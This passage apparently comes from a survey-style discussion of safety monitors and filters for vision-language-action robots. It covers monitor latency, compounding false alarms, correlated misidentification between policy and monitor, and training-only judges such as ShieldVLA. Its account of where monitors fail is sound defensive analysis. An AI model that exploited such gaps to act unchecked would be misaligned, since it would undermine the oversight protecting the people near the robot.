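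The main difficulty is speed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common setup in which a filter checks every command while a vision-language model checks the scene about once a second. A moving blade could reach a hand between two of the model's checks, and SEAL's judge would be even slower, taking 7 to 10 seconds per answer.

The monitor's delay matters less when the robot picks the wrong object. Reaching for a phone, lifting it and carrying it to a drawer takes several seconds, and the robot can put it back, so a monitor that detects the mistake after two seconds still prevents most of the harm. Such a monitor is a poor choice for steps that are quick and hard to undo, such as pouring water over the phone, where a check before the movement is much better.

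The watcher also makes mistakes, and frequent checks multiply them. Suppose it wrongly sees a problem in 1% of its checks, and that these errors are independent. Over a task of 30 seconds with one check per second, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

An engineer could require two alarms in a row, which would sharply reduce false alarms but add another second of delay. Repeating the check is less useful for missed problems, because the errors are often not independent. If a phone half hidden under a cloth looks like a knife handle in one image, it will probably look like one in the next. The policy may have made the same mistake, since it was also built from a vision-language model. A second camera angle would probably help more than another check from the same angle.

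The AEGIS safety filter relies on a model to identify the obstacle. Its calculation for keeping the gripper away from that obstacle is exact, but if the model picks the wrong object, the filter protects that object instead. An engineer can reduce this risk by always including people's hands on the list of obstacles, so that the model only has to identify the others.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) avoids the delay by using the judge only in training. A vision-language model scores scenes against a list of safety criteria, and the policy learns to avoid scenes with low scores. The finished robot runs without a judge or a filter, so it reacts as fast as any other VLA. *ShieldVLA* presents this as an advantage because the robot needs no extra software. However, any mistakes in the scores may have become part of the robot's behaviour, and nothing catches them while it moves. A robot that handles knives near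 people would be safer with a filter as well.
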